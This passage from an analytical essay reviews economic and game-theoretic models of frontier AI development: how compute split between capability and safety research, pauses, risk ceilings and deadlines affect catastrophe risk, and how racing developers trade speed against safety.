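Here xK is the computing power used for capability research, and ε measures how strongly speed responds to it. Gan sets ε to 0.5, so a company needs four times the computing power to move twice as fast. φ(F) is the productivity of research done with an AI of capability F. It rises tenfold during takeoff, which represents AI accelerating its own development.

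Computing power also grows eightfold in 18 months, so research at full speed is 28 times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the beginning. The company needs 15 months to cover the first half of the capability range and three to cover the second.

Growing computing power also makes slowing down less effective. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion paper using the same model, Gan calculates that halving a company's research share delays the end of takeoff by 4.1 months, compared with 7.5 months if computing power did not grow.

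Safety knowledge S accumulates at the rate

S′ = σ·y(s), where y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5·√(s/0.05).

Safety productivity, σ, is the knowledge gained per month when the company gives safety research its usual 5 percent of computing power. Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power, for example because staff learn from the models they have already deployed. The other half has diminishing returns to computing power. A company that gives safety research all its computing power, 20 times the usual share, learns only 2.74 times as fast.

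Capability and knowledge together determine the danger:

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F)·F′]·e^(−S).

As before, h(F) is the state hazard per month and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability. Multiplying k(F) by the speed F′ gives a monthly rate. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both hazards by the same proportion, halving them each time S rises by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). In the basic version, knowledge never goes out of date, so a safety result about the first model protects equally well against the last model.

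| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Full-speed takeoff | 18 months | AI Futures Project's example |
| Risk at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's example |
| Risk after a 12-month pause at the start | 40% | The project's figure for the safety-case regime; the pause is Gan's assumption |
| Longest delay allowed | 12 months | The project's estimate of the time China would need to catch up |
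| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Illustrative |
| Usual split of computing power | 50% capability, 5% safety, 45% customers | Assumed |
| Split of the danger at full speed | Half state hazard, half step hazard | Assumed |
| Timing of the danger | Three quarters in the second half of the capability range | Assumed |

Gan checks some of the assumed inputs against Anthropic's published figures. Anthropic's spending on computing power doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026, which he calls a fast case. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 to 38 percent of that spending, a smaller share than the one assumed in the model.

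With these inputs, the hazard rate at full speed rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month. Three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months.

### Fitting the productivity of safety research

Because nobody has measured σ, Gan works backwards from the 40 percent figure. He assumes that the safety-case regime has the same effect as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff. During the pause, safety research keeps its usual share and computing power stops growing. Afterwards, development continues along the full-speed path. This gives the equation

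h(0)·(1 − e^(−12σ))/σ + e^(−12σ)·1.386 = 0.511.

The first term, the cumulative hazard during the pause, is small because the first model's state hazard is only 0.00235 a month. The second term is the cumulative hazard of full-speed development, 1.386, reduced by a year's worth of new knowledge. The right side is the cumulative hazard that corresponds to a 40 percent risk.

The solution is σ = 0.0861, so each month of safety research cuts all later hazard by 8.3 percent. Twelve months reduce it from 1.386 to 0.493, or 35.6 percent of its original value. The pause itself adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511.

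Gan states that equating the regime with a pause is his own assumption. The AI Futures Project never equates the two, and it expects the regime to reduce risk partly by other means. Companies would withdraw a model they caught misbehaving, choose designs whose reasoning people can read, and pay for expensive monitoring. Gan's assumption credits the whole reduction to a year of ordinary research, which makes that research look very productive. If research during the pause lowered the risk only to 60 percent, and other measures accounted for the rest of the reduction, the same equation would give a σ of about 0.037, less than half of Gan's value.

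### Why a ceiling and a deadline can conflict

Gan's risk ceiling is a total hazard rate of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Under his deadline, each level of capability must arrive no more than 12 months after its full-speed date, so takeoff can last at most 30 months.

The ceiling is hardest to meet just before the end. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Step hazard can only add to this, so the company needs at least ln 57, or 4.05, of safety knowledge by then, enough to halve the hazard 5.8 times. If it puts all its computing power into safety research, it gains 0.0861 × 2.74, or 0.236, a month, so it needs at least 4.05/0.236, or 17.2, months.

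If c is the ceiling and a is the true productivity of safety research as a fraction of the fitted value, the general rule is

T ≥ ln[h(1)/c] / (a·σ·2.74).

The company needs 17.2 months at the fitted productivity, well within the 30 available, but would need 34 months at half that productivity. The two promises become incompatible when productivity, a, falls below 17.2/30, or 0.57. Below that point, reordering research and development can't help, because the company can't produce the necessary knowledge in time. A government that can't rule out such low productivity can't guarantee both promises, and has to decide in advance which one it would break.

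The minimum time responds much more to productivity than to the ceiling, which enters only through a logarithm. Lowering the ceiling to exactly 1 percent a month per company raises the minimum from 17.2 to 19.3 months. Under the original ceiling, lowering σ to 0.037 and refitting the hazards so that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk raises the minimum to about 31.5 months, and no plan could then keep both promises.

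The rule also assumes that research can reduce the hazard without limit. The ceiling is 1.7 percent of the final model's unprotected hazard. If even 2 percent of that hazard came from problems that research couldn't solve, the company could never meet the ceiling.

A ceiling on the monthly hazard lowers the probability of catastrophe only if the hazard stays well below it most of the time. A company that stayed exactly at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would accumulate a hazard of 1.48, which gives a 77 percent probability of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed.

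### Learning first, then replaying development

Gan's plan for keeping both promises, which he calls learn-then-replay, relies on the growth of computing power. For 12 months the company stops improving its models and puts everything into safety research. It then follows the full-speed path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the company can develop at the original speed with 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent. The other 87.5 percent stays in safety research.

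A company developing at full speed also incurs step hazard, which doubles the final hazard, so it must halve the hazard once more, which raises the total knowledge it needs to 4.74. At 0.69 times the fitted productivity, the year of learning supplies 1.96 and the replay supplies 2.78, which is just enough, so the plan works at that productivity or higher. Between 0.57 and 0.69 times the fitted productivity, Gan neither gives a plan that works nor proves that none exists.

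At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with about 88 percent for full-speed development by Gan's equations. Gan instead compares the 8 percent with the 75 percent risk in his full-speed scenario, which is based on the fitted productivity. At that productivity, the plan lowers the risk from 75 to 2 percent.

This plan leaves customers without service for 30 months. Gan measures the value of services by the square root of their quality times the computing power behind them, discounted at 3 percent a year. By this measure, customers lose everything in the first two years but only 13 percent over five years, because services are much more valuable after takeoff. A government that could rule out productivity below the fitted value could choose a version that takes less from customers. The company would learn for 7.5 months and then give customers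 39 percent of its computing power during the replay. Customers would lose 4.1 percent over five years and 52 percent over two, and the risk would be 8 percent.

The weakest part of the plan is its financing. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months whatever the company does, but the company earns nothing from customers for two and a half years, so somebody else would have to pay for the new chips. Slower growth would also leave less spare computing power for safety research during the replay, though diminishing returns limit the effect. In a simpler version with only state hazard, the plan needs 3.3 percent more productivity than the theoretical minimum, or 17 percent more if computing power doesn't grow.

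The low risk figures also conflict with the views of Lifland, an AI Futures Project staff member who helped write the worked example. By Gan's account, the slowdown that Amodei (2026) called for in *We Must Pace the Frontier* would gain a year or two. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a reply to the follow-up essay, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years, far more than the American lead allows. He doubts that people are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the research. Gan's model reproduces the example's 75 and 40 percent, but implies that one intensive year of research followed by a careful replay would bring the risk down to 2 percent. Someone who shares Lifland's view should assume a much lower σ, or a part of the hazard that research can't quickly remove.

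### Early and late pauses

For a short pause followed by the same development path, the value of a month is

m·A − w.

A month of pause is worth mA − w, where m is the knowledge gained in that month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead and w is the hazard rate from keeping the current model in use. At the start of takeoff, with the usual 5 percent of computing power devoted to safety research, a month is worth 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. By month 15 it is worth only about 0.04, because keeping the current model in use has become dangerous, although most of the danger is still ahead. From month 15.9 onwards, the value is negative.

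Moving the capability researchers' computing power into safety research more than doubles the value of an early month of pausing, to 0.255, and keeps the value of pausing positive until month 16.7. If the company gives all its computing power to customers instead, learning continues at half the usual speed and pausing stops being beneficial at month 14.8.

The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, arguing that people will then have smarter AI systems to help with alignment and governance, which makes the time more valuable. Gan tests this by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff. He also tests what happens if half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies at the end. The table gives the results for a 12-month pause in which the computing power from capability research goes to safety research.

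| Productivity at the end of takeoff | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Even in the last case, waiting lowers the risk by only three percentage points. One reason is that capability rises late. By month 12 the company has covered less than a third of the range, so research that will eventually be three times as productive is only 1.4 times as productive. Another reason is that an immediate pause at the fitted productivity leaves a cumulative hazard of only 0.16, about as much as a company at full speed has already accumulated by month 12. As long as knowledge doesn't go out of date, a pause that starts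 after month 12 can't do better than an immediate one, even if research has become infinitely productive.

That argument is weaker if early research is less productive. At half the fitted productivity, an immediate pause leaves a hazard of about 0.47, and the same cut-off is not reached until month 16. The case for pausing early therefore depends on research being highly productive from the beginning, which is the most doubtful part of the calibration.

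Knowledge going out of date makes the ceiling and the deadline harder to meet, but has less effect on the timing. If half of the knowledge is lost during takeoff, learn-then-replay needs 1.07 times the fitted productivity to meet the ceiling and the deadline, instead of 0.69 times.

A ceiling can also force a company to pause later than would be best. In the last case in the table, a company that pauses for 12 months and then returns to its usual safety share can't meet Gan's original ceiling, no matter when the pause starts. If the ceiling is 0.15 a month, about three times looser, the company can meet it only by starting the pause between months 13.5 and 15.8. Research done earlier isn't productive enough to protect the final models, and after month 15.8 the company has already broken the ceiling. The best pause that meets the looser ceiling leaves a 32 percent risk, compared with 27 percent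 for a pause that starts at month 9.2.

### The same year of delay, used in different ways

Gan also compares the AI Futures Project's options directly. He adjusts each one so that the most delayed level of capability arrives 12 months late, and scales the hazards so that full speed always carries a 75 percent risk.

| Rule | Risk in the main scenario | Research half as productive | Research three times as productive by the end |
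|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 16% | 40% | 12% |
| Pause, with freed computing power used for safety | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Pause, with all computing power used for customers | 63% | 67% | 62% |
| Risk ceiling | 65% | 96% | 10% |
| Only older models for AI research | 68% | 81% | 56% |

In the main scenario, rules with the same maximum delay leave a risk of anywhere from 16 to 68 percent, so the length of a delay does not predict its effect well. The rules that do well move computing power into safety research early. Gan's compute floors, which give safety research 25 percent of computing power and capability research 7.7 percent from the start, are close to the AI Futures Project's example.

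The project prefers the risk ceiling, which does badly in the main scenario. Gan assumes that the company develops at full speed until it reaches the ceiling in month 13, then slows just enough to stay there. The company therefore spends most of its extra year with dangerous models, when little hazard is left for new knowledge to prevent. The remaining risk is 65 percent, far above the 40 percent the project expects from its regime. If research becomes much more productive late in takeoff, as the project believes it will, the ceiling becomes the best of the five rules.

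However, a ceiling doesn't require the company to wait until month 13. Learn-then-replay meets the same ceiling and deadline with a risk of 2 percent at the fitted productivity. A government that relied on a ceiling would therefore also have to consider how companies comply with it.

If safety research is weaker than expected, the risk rises under compute floors because their dates are fixed. A ceiling fixes the hazard rate instead, so the delay grows, to 25 months at half the fitted productivity and 52 months at a quarter. The longer exposure can outweigh the lower monthly hazard rate. At half the fitted productivity, with the risk at full speed still 75 percent, keeping the original ceiling raises the risk to 82 percent.

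If research achieves nothing, compute floors raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points and the restriction to older models raises it by 16.8, because both prolong the exposure to dangerous models. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, but a pause that begins after month 12.8 raises it. The early pause helps because computing power keeps growing while the company waits, so the company later passes through the most dangerous levels more quickly. This benefit would shrink or disappear if the hazard rate rose more than in proportion to speed, a condition that Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe. The AI Futures Project considers rapid catching-up dangerous in itself, and warns that idle computing power could cause a very fast takeoff once an international agreement ended.

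The company can also reduce the risk without delaying any level of capability. In the companion paper, it takes computing power for safety research only from customer services and uses more of it early on. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive during takeoff, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent.

Whether customers or capability research should supply the extra computing power depends on how much customers can use after takeoff. If they can use more than about 63.5 percent of all computing power, finishing late causes a large loss, and taking the extra computing power from customers causes a smaller one. Otherwise, slowing capability research as well leads to a smaller loss.

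### Longer takeoffs and lower risks

Gan repeats the analysis for a slow case, in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months, but its forecasters' 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

With more time to learn, the ceiling and the deadline can both be met unless productivity is below 50 percent of its fitted value, and learn-then-replay works at 59 percent or above. Under this plan, customers lose 43 percent of their services over five years, because they now receive nothing for 48 months. If half of all early knowledge goes out of date, the best time for a pause moves from month 2.1 to month 21.3.

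Gan readjusts the hazards so that full speed carries a 75 percent risk in both cases, so these results don't show whether a slower takeoff is safer. His equations can be used to test this if each level of capability stays as dangerous as in the 18-month scenario and only the speed of research changes. The table gives the risk when research is slower by a constant factor, so takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18.

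| Productivity of safety research | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted value | 75% | 35% |
| Half the fitted value | 75% | 57% |
| None | 75% | 82% |

At the fitted productivity of safety research, doubling the length of takeoff cuts the risk by more than half. At half that productivity, it cuts the risk by about a quarter, and if safety research achieves nothing, it increases the risk.

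Gan also reruns the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent. These are closer to other estimates he cites, such as the forecasting group Samotsvety's 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. The limits of 0.57 and 0.69 don't change, because he assumes that the early pause removes the same share of the hazard as before, and he lowers the ceiling in proportion, to 0.0102 a month for a full-speed risk of 25 percent and 0.0018 for 5 percent. The final model is therefore always 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows.

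A government might instead keep the original ceiling of 0.0492 in the less dangerous world. Gan doesn't study this case, but his rule for the minimum time applies to it. With a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the company would need at least 10.5 months of learning instead of 17.2, and the two promises would be compatible unless productivity fell below 0.35 times its fitted value.

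## Adding rivals who choose their level of safety once

Gan's model of a risk ceiling and a deadline represents foreign competition only as the deadline, so it doesn't explain why a company would take fewer precautions because a rival is catching up. In the simplest models that do, every developer chooses its level of safety once, at the start, knowing that caution will slow it down.

### A single choice between speed and safety

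Armstrong and colleagues wrote the first model of this kind in 2013 and published it in a journal in 2016. In it, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

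A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e, called enmity, is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The range of capabilities, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all precautions adds one point to its score. That rarely changes the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 5, but it can nearly always do so if they range from 0 to 0.5.

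The model assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. The equilibrium is easiest to find when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s·e, the chance that the AI works times the extra payoff from owning it. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. Gain and loss balance when s·e/µ = 1/n, so

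s = µ/(e·n),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(e·n − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Stronger teams choose more safety, so the danger comes from races in which every team is weak. If all capabilities are public, only the gap ∆ between the top two teams matters. The leader chooses s = ∆/e, which is just risky enough that the second team gains nothing by cutting its own safety to overtake.

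In one example, two teams have full enmity (e = 1) and capabilities between 0 and 2. With no information, both choose s = 1 and there is no disaster. With private information, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its own capability. The stronger team wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is 33 percent. With public information, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to 1. Its safety averages 0.58, so the chance of disaster is 42 percent. The table compares this case with others.

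| Teams | Range of capability, µ | Enmity, e | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Reducing enmity or widening the range of capabilities never makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does, but it can reduce the danger when information is private and skill matters a lot, because the winner among many teams is rarely weak. For example, with µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

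Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is always the safest condition, and that whether public or private knowledge is worse depends on enmity and on how much skill matters. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to the no-information case, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A field in which companies publish test results for each new model is closer to the public-information case.

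### What the model needs before it can say anything about dates

This model has no dates, so time comes up only in the account of how teams might reach the equilibrium, in which each team repeatedly lowers its safety a little in response to the others. Taken literally, that account implies that a short race is safer, because it might end before the teams had cut their precautions to the equilibrium level.

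The conclusion that an early arrival is more dangerous requires an added assumption about what the extra years change. For example, they might widen the gaps between competitors, in which case an early arrival would mean a smaller µ. With two teams, full enmity and public information, cutting µ from 2 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 percent.

But leads can also shrink with time, if followers copy the leaders faster than the leaders advance. Whether a close race is more dangerous than one with a wide gap can depend on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford and colleagues, models states that decide when to deploy a risky technology. If the states are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind doesn't use the technology unless it catches up, so a wide gap lowers the risk. A 2021 paper by the same authors found that a wider gap raises the risk when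 hostility is high, according to *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023).

Alternatively, the extra years might make precautions work better, so that developers get more safety at any given speed. Suppose a winner with safety level s succeeds with probability q·s, where q is the probability that a completely careful team succeeds. Since q multiplies every team's payoffs equally, it does not change their choice of s. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models safety learning with the curve 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the rate of learning and τ is time. If q follows this curve and λ is 10 percent a year, q is 39 percent after five years and 63 percent after ten.

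Without a race, those five extra years would lower the chance of disaster from 61 to 37 percent, or 24 percentage points. With the two racing teams, whose average safety is 58 percent, the same five years would lower it from 77 to 63 percent, or 14 points. Under this assumption, competition makes extra time less valuable because the teams don't use everything researchers learn.

This version fails if more competitors enter during the extra years, as McAleese feared would happen if hardware became cheaper. If the number of teams in the example rises from two to five during the five extra years, the chance of disaster rises from 77 to 79 percent, so waiting does not reduce the risk. The assumption that q drops out may also be wrong, because developers who find safety easier might decide it is safe to go faster.

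A race model in which each laboratory chooses only once can still include time. In Gan's *Prizes* paper, each laboratory chooses the share of computing power it will devote to capability research, and that share determines both the arrival date and how many months of safety research come before it. Safety spending is fixed in this model, so laboratories choose only how fast to go.

### Luck, computing power and budgets

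In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. Two states compete, each with a performance k equal to its capability minus its safety, and state i wins with probability

e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j)).

The parameter m, called decisiveness, measures how reliably better performance wins. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55 percent chance of winning if m is 2, and 65 percent if m is 6. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

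Luck makes the race safer, because cutting corners does less to improve a team's chance of winning. With no information, full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1, the model's formula gives a 50 percent chance of disaster when the better performer always wins, 35 percent when m is 6 and zero when m is 2. Luck also affects whether sharing information is dangerous. Publishing capabilities raises the risk when it shows rivals that they are closely matched, and lowers it when it shows that they are far apart. When luck can decide the race, closely matched rivals cut fewer corners, so public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. In the plotted case, public knowledge becomes the safer of the two when m falls to about 6.

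Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness rises as the goal gets nearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942, the American government could accurately forecast how much longer the bomb would take and was spending far more on it. The case fits the model, but by 1942 the United States was also at war, which would explain the secrecy and haste just as well.

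If they are right about decisiveness, developers might still be fairly careful when an AI breakthrough takes everyone by surprise. A breakthrough that developers had expected for years could come after a long period of cutting corners. The surprise breakthrough would leave less time to prepare but might still be safer in this respect.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, a state's caution has only half the effect. With no information, no luck, full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent.

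Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, replace fixed capabilities with computing power that companies buy. Each company divides its purchase between performance, p, and safety. A company's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance, and the odds that it avoids causing a disaster are

A·X^α·p^(−θ).

X is the computing power the company uses for safety, α is how strongly safety responds to it, and A is the productivity of safety work. θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. Performance rises with computing power raised to the power β.

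In the main version of the model, any company can cause the disaster, whether or not it wins. When the companies are identical, more expensive computing power makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a company has an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster. If it doubles its computing power for both purposes, that chance rises to 83 percent when θ is 0.5 and falls to 77 percent when θ is 1.5.

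This also links the date of a race to its danger, because computing power has become cheaper over the years. If safety gets much harder as systems improve, cheaper computing makes a later race more dangerous. Otherwise, it makes a later race safer. Nobody has a good estimate of θ. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that safety improves steadily with computing power on some tests, but say that far less research exists on this than on performance. They checked their results by computer for many combinations of parameters but did not prove them.

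The model also shows that subsidising one company can backfire. A small subsidy may only push its rival to cut back on safety, while a very large one lets the company win easily, so it can spend freely on safety. It can be safer to subsidise the company that fears disaster less, because the more fearful one won't give up as much safety to keep pace.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI would on average leave them worse off. Below that size, they would gain on average. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

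In this model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, and when there are few firms they can also make it safer. According to the UChicago Harris article, each firm can then afford both speed and safety. AI that arrives early because developers are rich can therefore be safer than AI that arrives late because they are poor. The model could also explain why executives ask for regulation while they race, since a rule that binds every firm relieves each one of the pressure to match its rivals.

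### Short races and long races

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) make the length of the race a parameter, W, the number of development rounds a safe team needs to finish. A safe team pays a cost c in each round. An unsafe team pays nothing and moves s times as fast, so it needs only W/s rounds. In each round the two teams share an income b from the products they already sell, in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a much larger prize, B, and teams that tie split it.

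An unsafe team runs two risks. With probability p_r, it suffers a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. In each round, somebody may also discover its unsafe work, in which case it earns no income for that round.

A population of 100 virtual teams meets in pairs. Teams tend to copy whichever strategies earn more, rather than calculating an equilibrium. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then do whatever their rival did last.

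The table gives average earnings per round with the paper's usual values: a prize of 10,000, an income of 4, a safety cost of 1 and an unsafe speed of 1.5. The chance of discovery is 50 percent a round.

| Team and rival | 100 rounds, 60% setback risk | 1,000,000 rounds, 20% setback risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 51 | 1.00 |
| Safe team, unsafe rival | 1.8 | 1.80 |
| Unsafe team, safe rival | 60.5 | 0.97 |
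| Both unsafe | 30.6 | 1.21 |

In the short race, the prize is worth 100 a round and the other gains and costs are small. Two safe teams earn 51 each and two unsafe teams only 30.6 each, so both would prefer a safe race. But an unsafe team earns more than a safe one whether its rival is safe or unsafe, so unsafe conduct spreads.

Leaving out the small incomes gives general rules for short races. Teams do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when (1 − p_r)·s < 1, or p_r > 1 − 1/s. Safety spreads only if safe teams earn more than unsafe ones against an even mix of both kinds of rival. This requires p_r > 1 − 1/(3s), because a safe team that meets an unsafe one wins nothing. At a speed of s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, every team would be better off if all were safe, but safety doesn't spread. Below 33 percent, the teams as a group do better by taking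 the risk. With more than two teams, the range in which safety fails to spread is wider, because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones.

In the long race, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, so teams earn most of their income from current products. A safe team collects the whole market whenever someone exposes its unsafe rival, which makes safety the better choice against either kind of rival. Yet two unsafe teams would earn 1.21 each, compared with 1.00 each for two safe teams. Han and colleagues conclude that a government should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races.

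That advice doesn't apply to catastrophes that could kill outsiders. The table shows the competitors' earnings, and in the basic model a setback ruins only the team that caused it. A second version spreads the harm among the competitors but still leaves outsiders unharmed.

The model supports the claim that short races are less safe, because in a long race the prize is worth less per round than steady sales. This reason is unusual in that developers learn nothing from the extra time and the risk of a setback stays the same. With a 60 percent setback risk and a 10 percent chance of discovery, always being safe does better than always being unsafe once a race is longer than about 22,000 rounds. That is about 60 years if a round is a day, but the model doesn't specify the length of a round. An extension, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), again compares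 100 rounds with a million, which leaves out most of the range people argue about.

Teams respond to the prize they expect, so their forecast of AGI's arrival may matter more than the true date. Developers who wrongly believed that AGI was close would behave as if they were in a short race. Han and colleagues mention that talk of imminent AGI could affect the race in this way, but they don't model it.

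### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar race online. Each participant played a company competing against one other company. They recruited 471 participants, 340 of whom completed the experiment, and based their main analysis on 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

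In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and from then on had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them. The winner, or both players after a tie, could then suffer a setback that wiped out their earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

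Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. They expected players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent to be more cautious than those facing 60 percent, but the two groups behaved almost identically (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations). They also expected players' general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, to predict their choices, but it didn't. The group with a 10 percent maximum, added later, chose Unsafe more often than the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation.

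The rules of the game may explain the first failure. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses Safe. If the other does the same, each gets 59 points. If the other chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize. Taking this small risk raises the expected payoff in every group. Even in the 90 percent group, the setback risk is then only 10 percent, and the expected payoff is about 99 points.

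The finding in the title comes from an analysis the researchers decided on afterwards. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 percent, which would take a 60 percent chance to 67 percent. The result is fragile, because its p-value of 0.048 is just under the usual limit of 0.05 and rises to 0.113 if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. The direction also reversed after rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, when players who were ahead tended to take more risks.

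In the main analysis, the rival's behaviour was a much better predictor. If the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe. The link was statistically significant in every main regression that included the rival's last move, but it was weaker in the preregistered analysis (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han warn that even this is only a correlation, because each move depends on everything both players did before.

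A game like this can show that people with no stake in AI and no special taste for risk tend to respond to a competitor's risk-taking by taking risks themselves. That makes it more plausible that executives would too. It can't show how often they would, because executives answer to boards, employees and regulators, and have far more to lose than the players did. The players also risked only their own earnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the company. And since every player had a rival, the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking competition caused.

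The experiment also doesn't test the effect of preparation time, including the prediction that teams take more risks when the finish is near, because all three groups played races of the same expected length. A test would give some players a long race with steady earnings and others a short race with the same prize. In models where developers respond to each other over time, they can also slow down or stop after seeing what a rival does.

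## Adding rivals who can slow down or stop

In Armstrong's race, each team chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to what its rivals do. Real developers can watch each other, and some say they would slow down if the others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said such a pause would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published in July, starts from that exchange. Fudenberg and Koh published a second game in September, and it is the better place to begin because it includes safety progress.

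### A race against a rising safety threshold

In the September game, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm that races for one unit of time gains one unit of capability. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster, which would permanently end both firms' profits, can happen only while the leading firm is above the threshold. The hazard rate stays the same or rises as the leader moves further above it. This is state risk, so a firm above the threshold remains dangerous during a pause until the threshold reaches its capability level.

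Suppose the safety threshold starts a distance d ahead of both firms. In each unit of time, a racing firm advances by 1 and the threshold advances by g, so the gap closes at a rate of 1 − g. The firms can therefore race without risk for d/(1 − g) units of time. If d is 1 and g is one half, they can race without risk for two units of time.

The same formula gives the value of a delay. If nobody develops AI for a year, safety gains a head start of g, which allows g/(1 − g) years of risk-free racing afterwards. That is nine years if g is 0.9, but less than six weeks if g is 0.1.

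A head start only postpones the danger, because its size doesn't affect whether the firms would rather race or pace themselves, and that preference determines what they do when they reach the threshold.

### When pacing pays

A firm's profit grows at a rate of α times its own speed and shrinks at a rate of β times its rival's speed, where α is larger than β. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace along the threshold at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they run no risk. With a discount rate of r, pacing forever is worth

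P = 1/(r − g(α − β))

for each unit of current profit, and racing forever is worth

R = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Here λ is the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard rate that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is under the real, changing hazard. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right side is the profit growth that both firms give up by slowing from full speed to g. If pacing lowered their annual profit growth by 20 percentage points, they would prefer to pace only if the effective hazard were at least 20 percent a year. Fudenberg and Koh note that this threshold would be lower if firms also counted the losses to everyone else.

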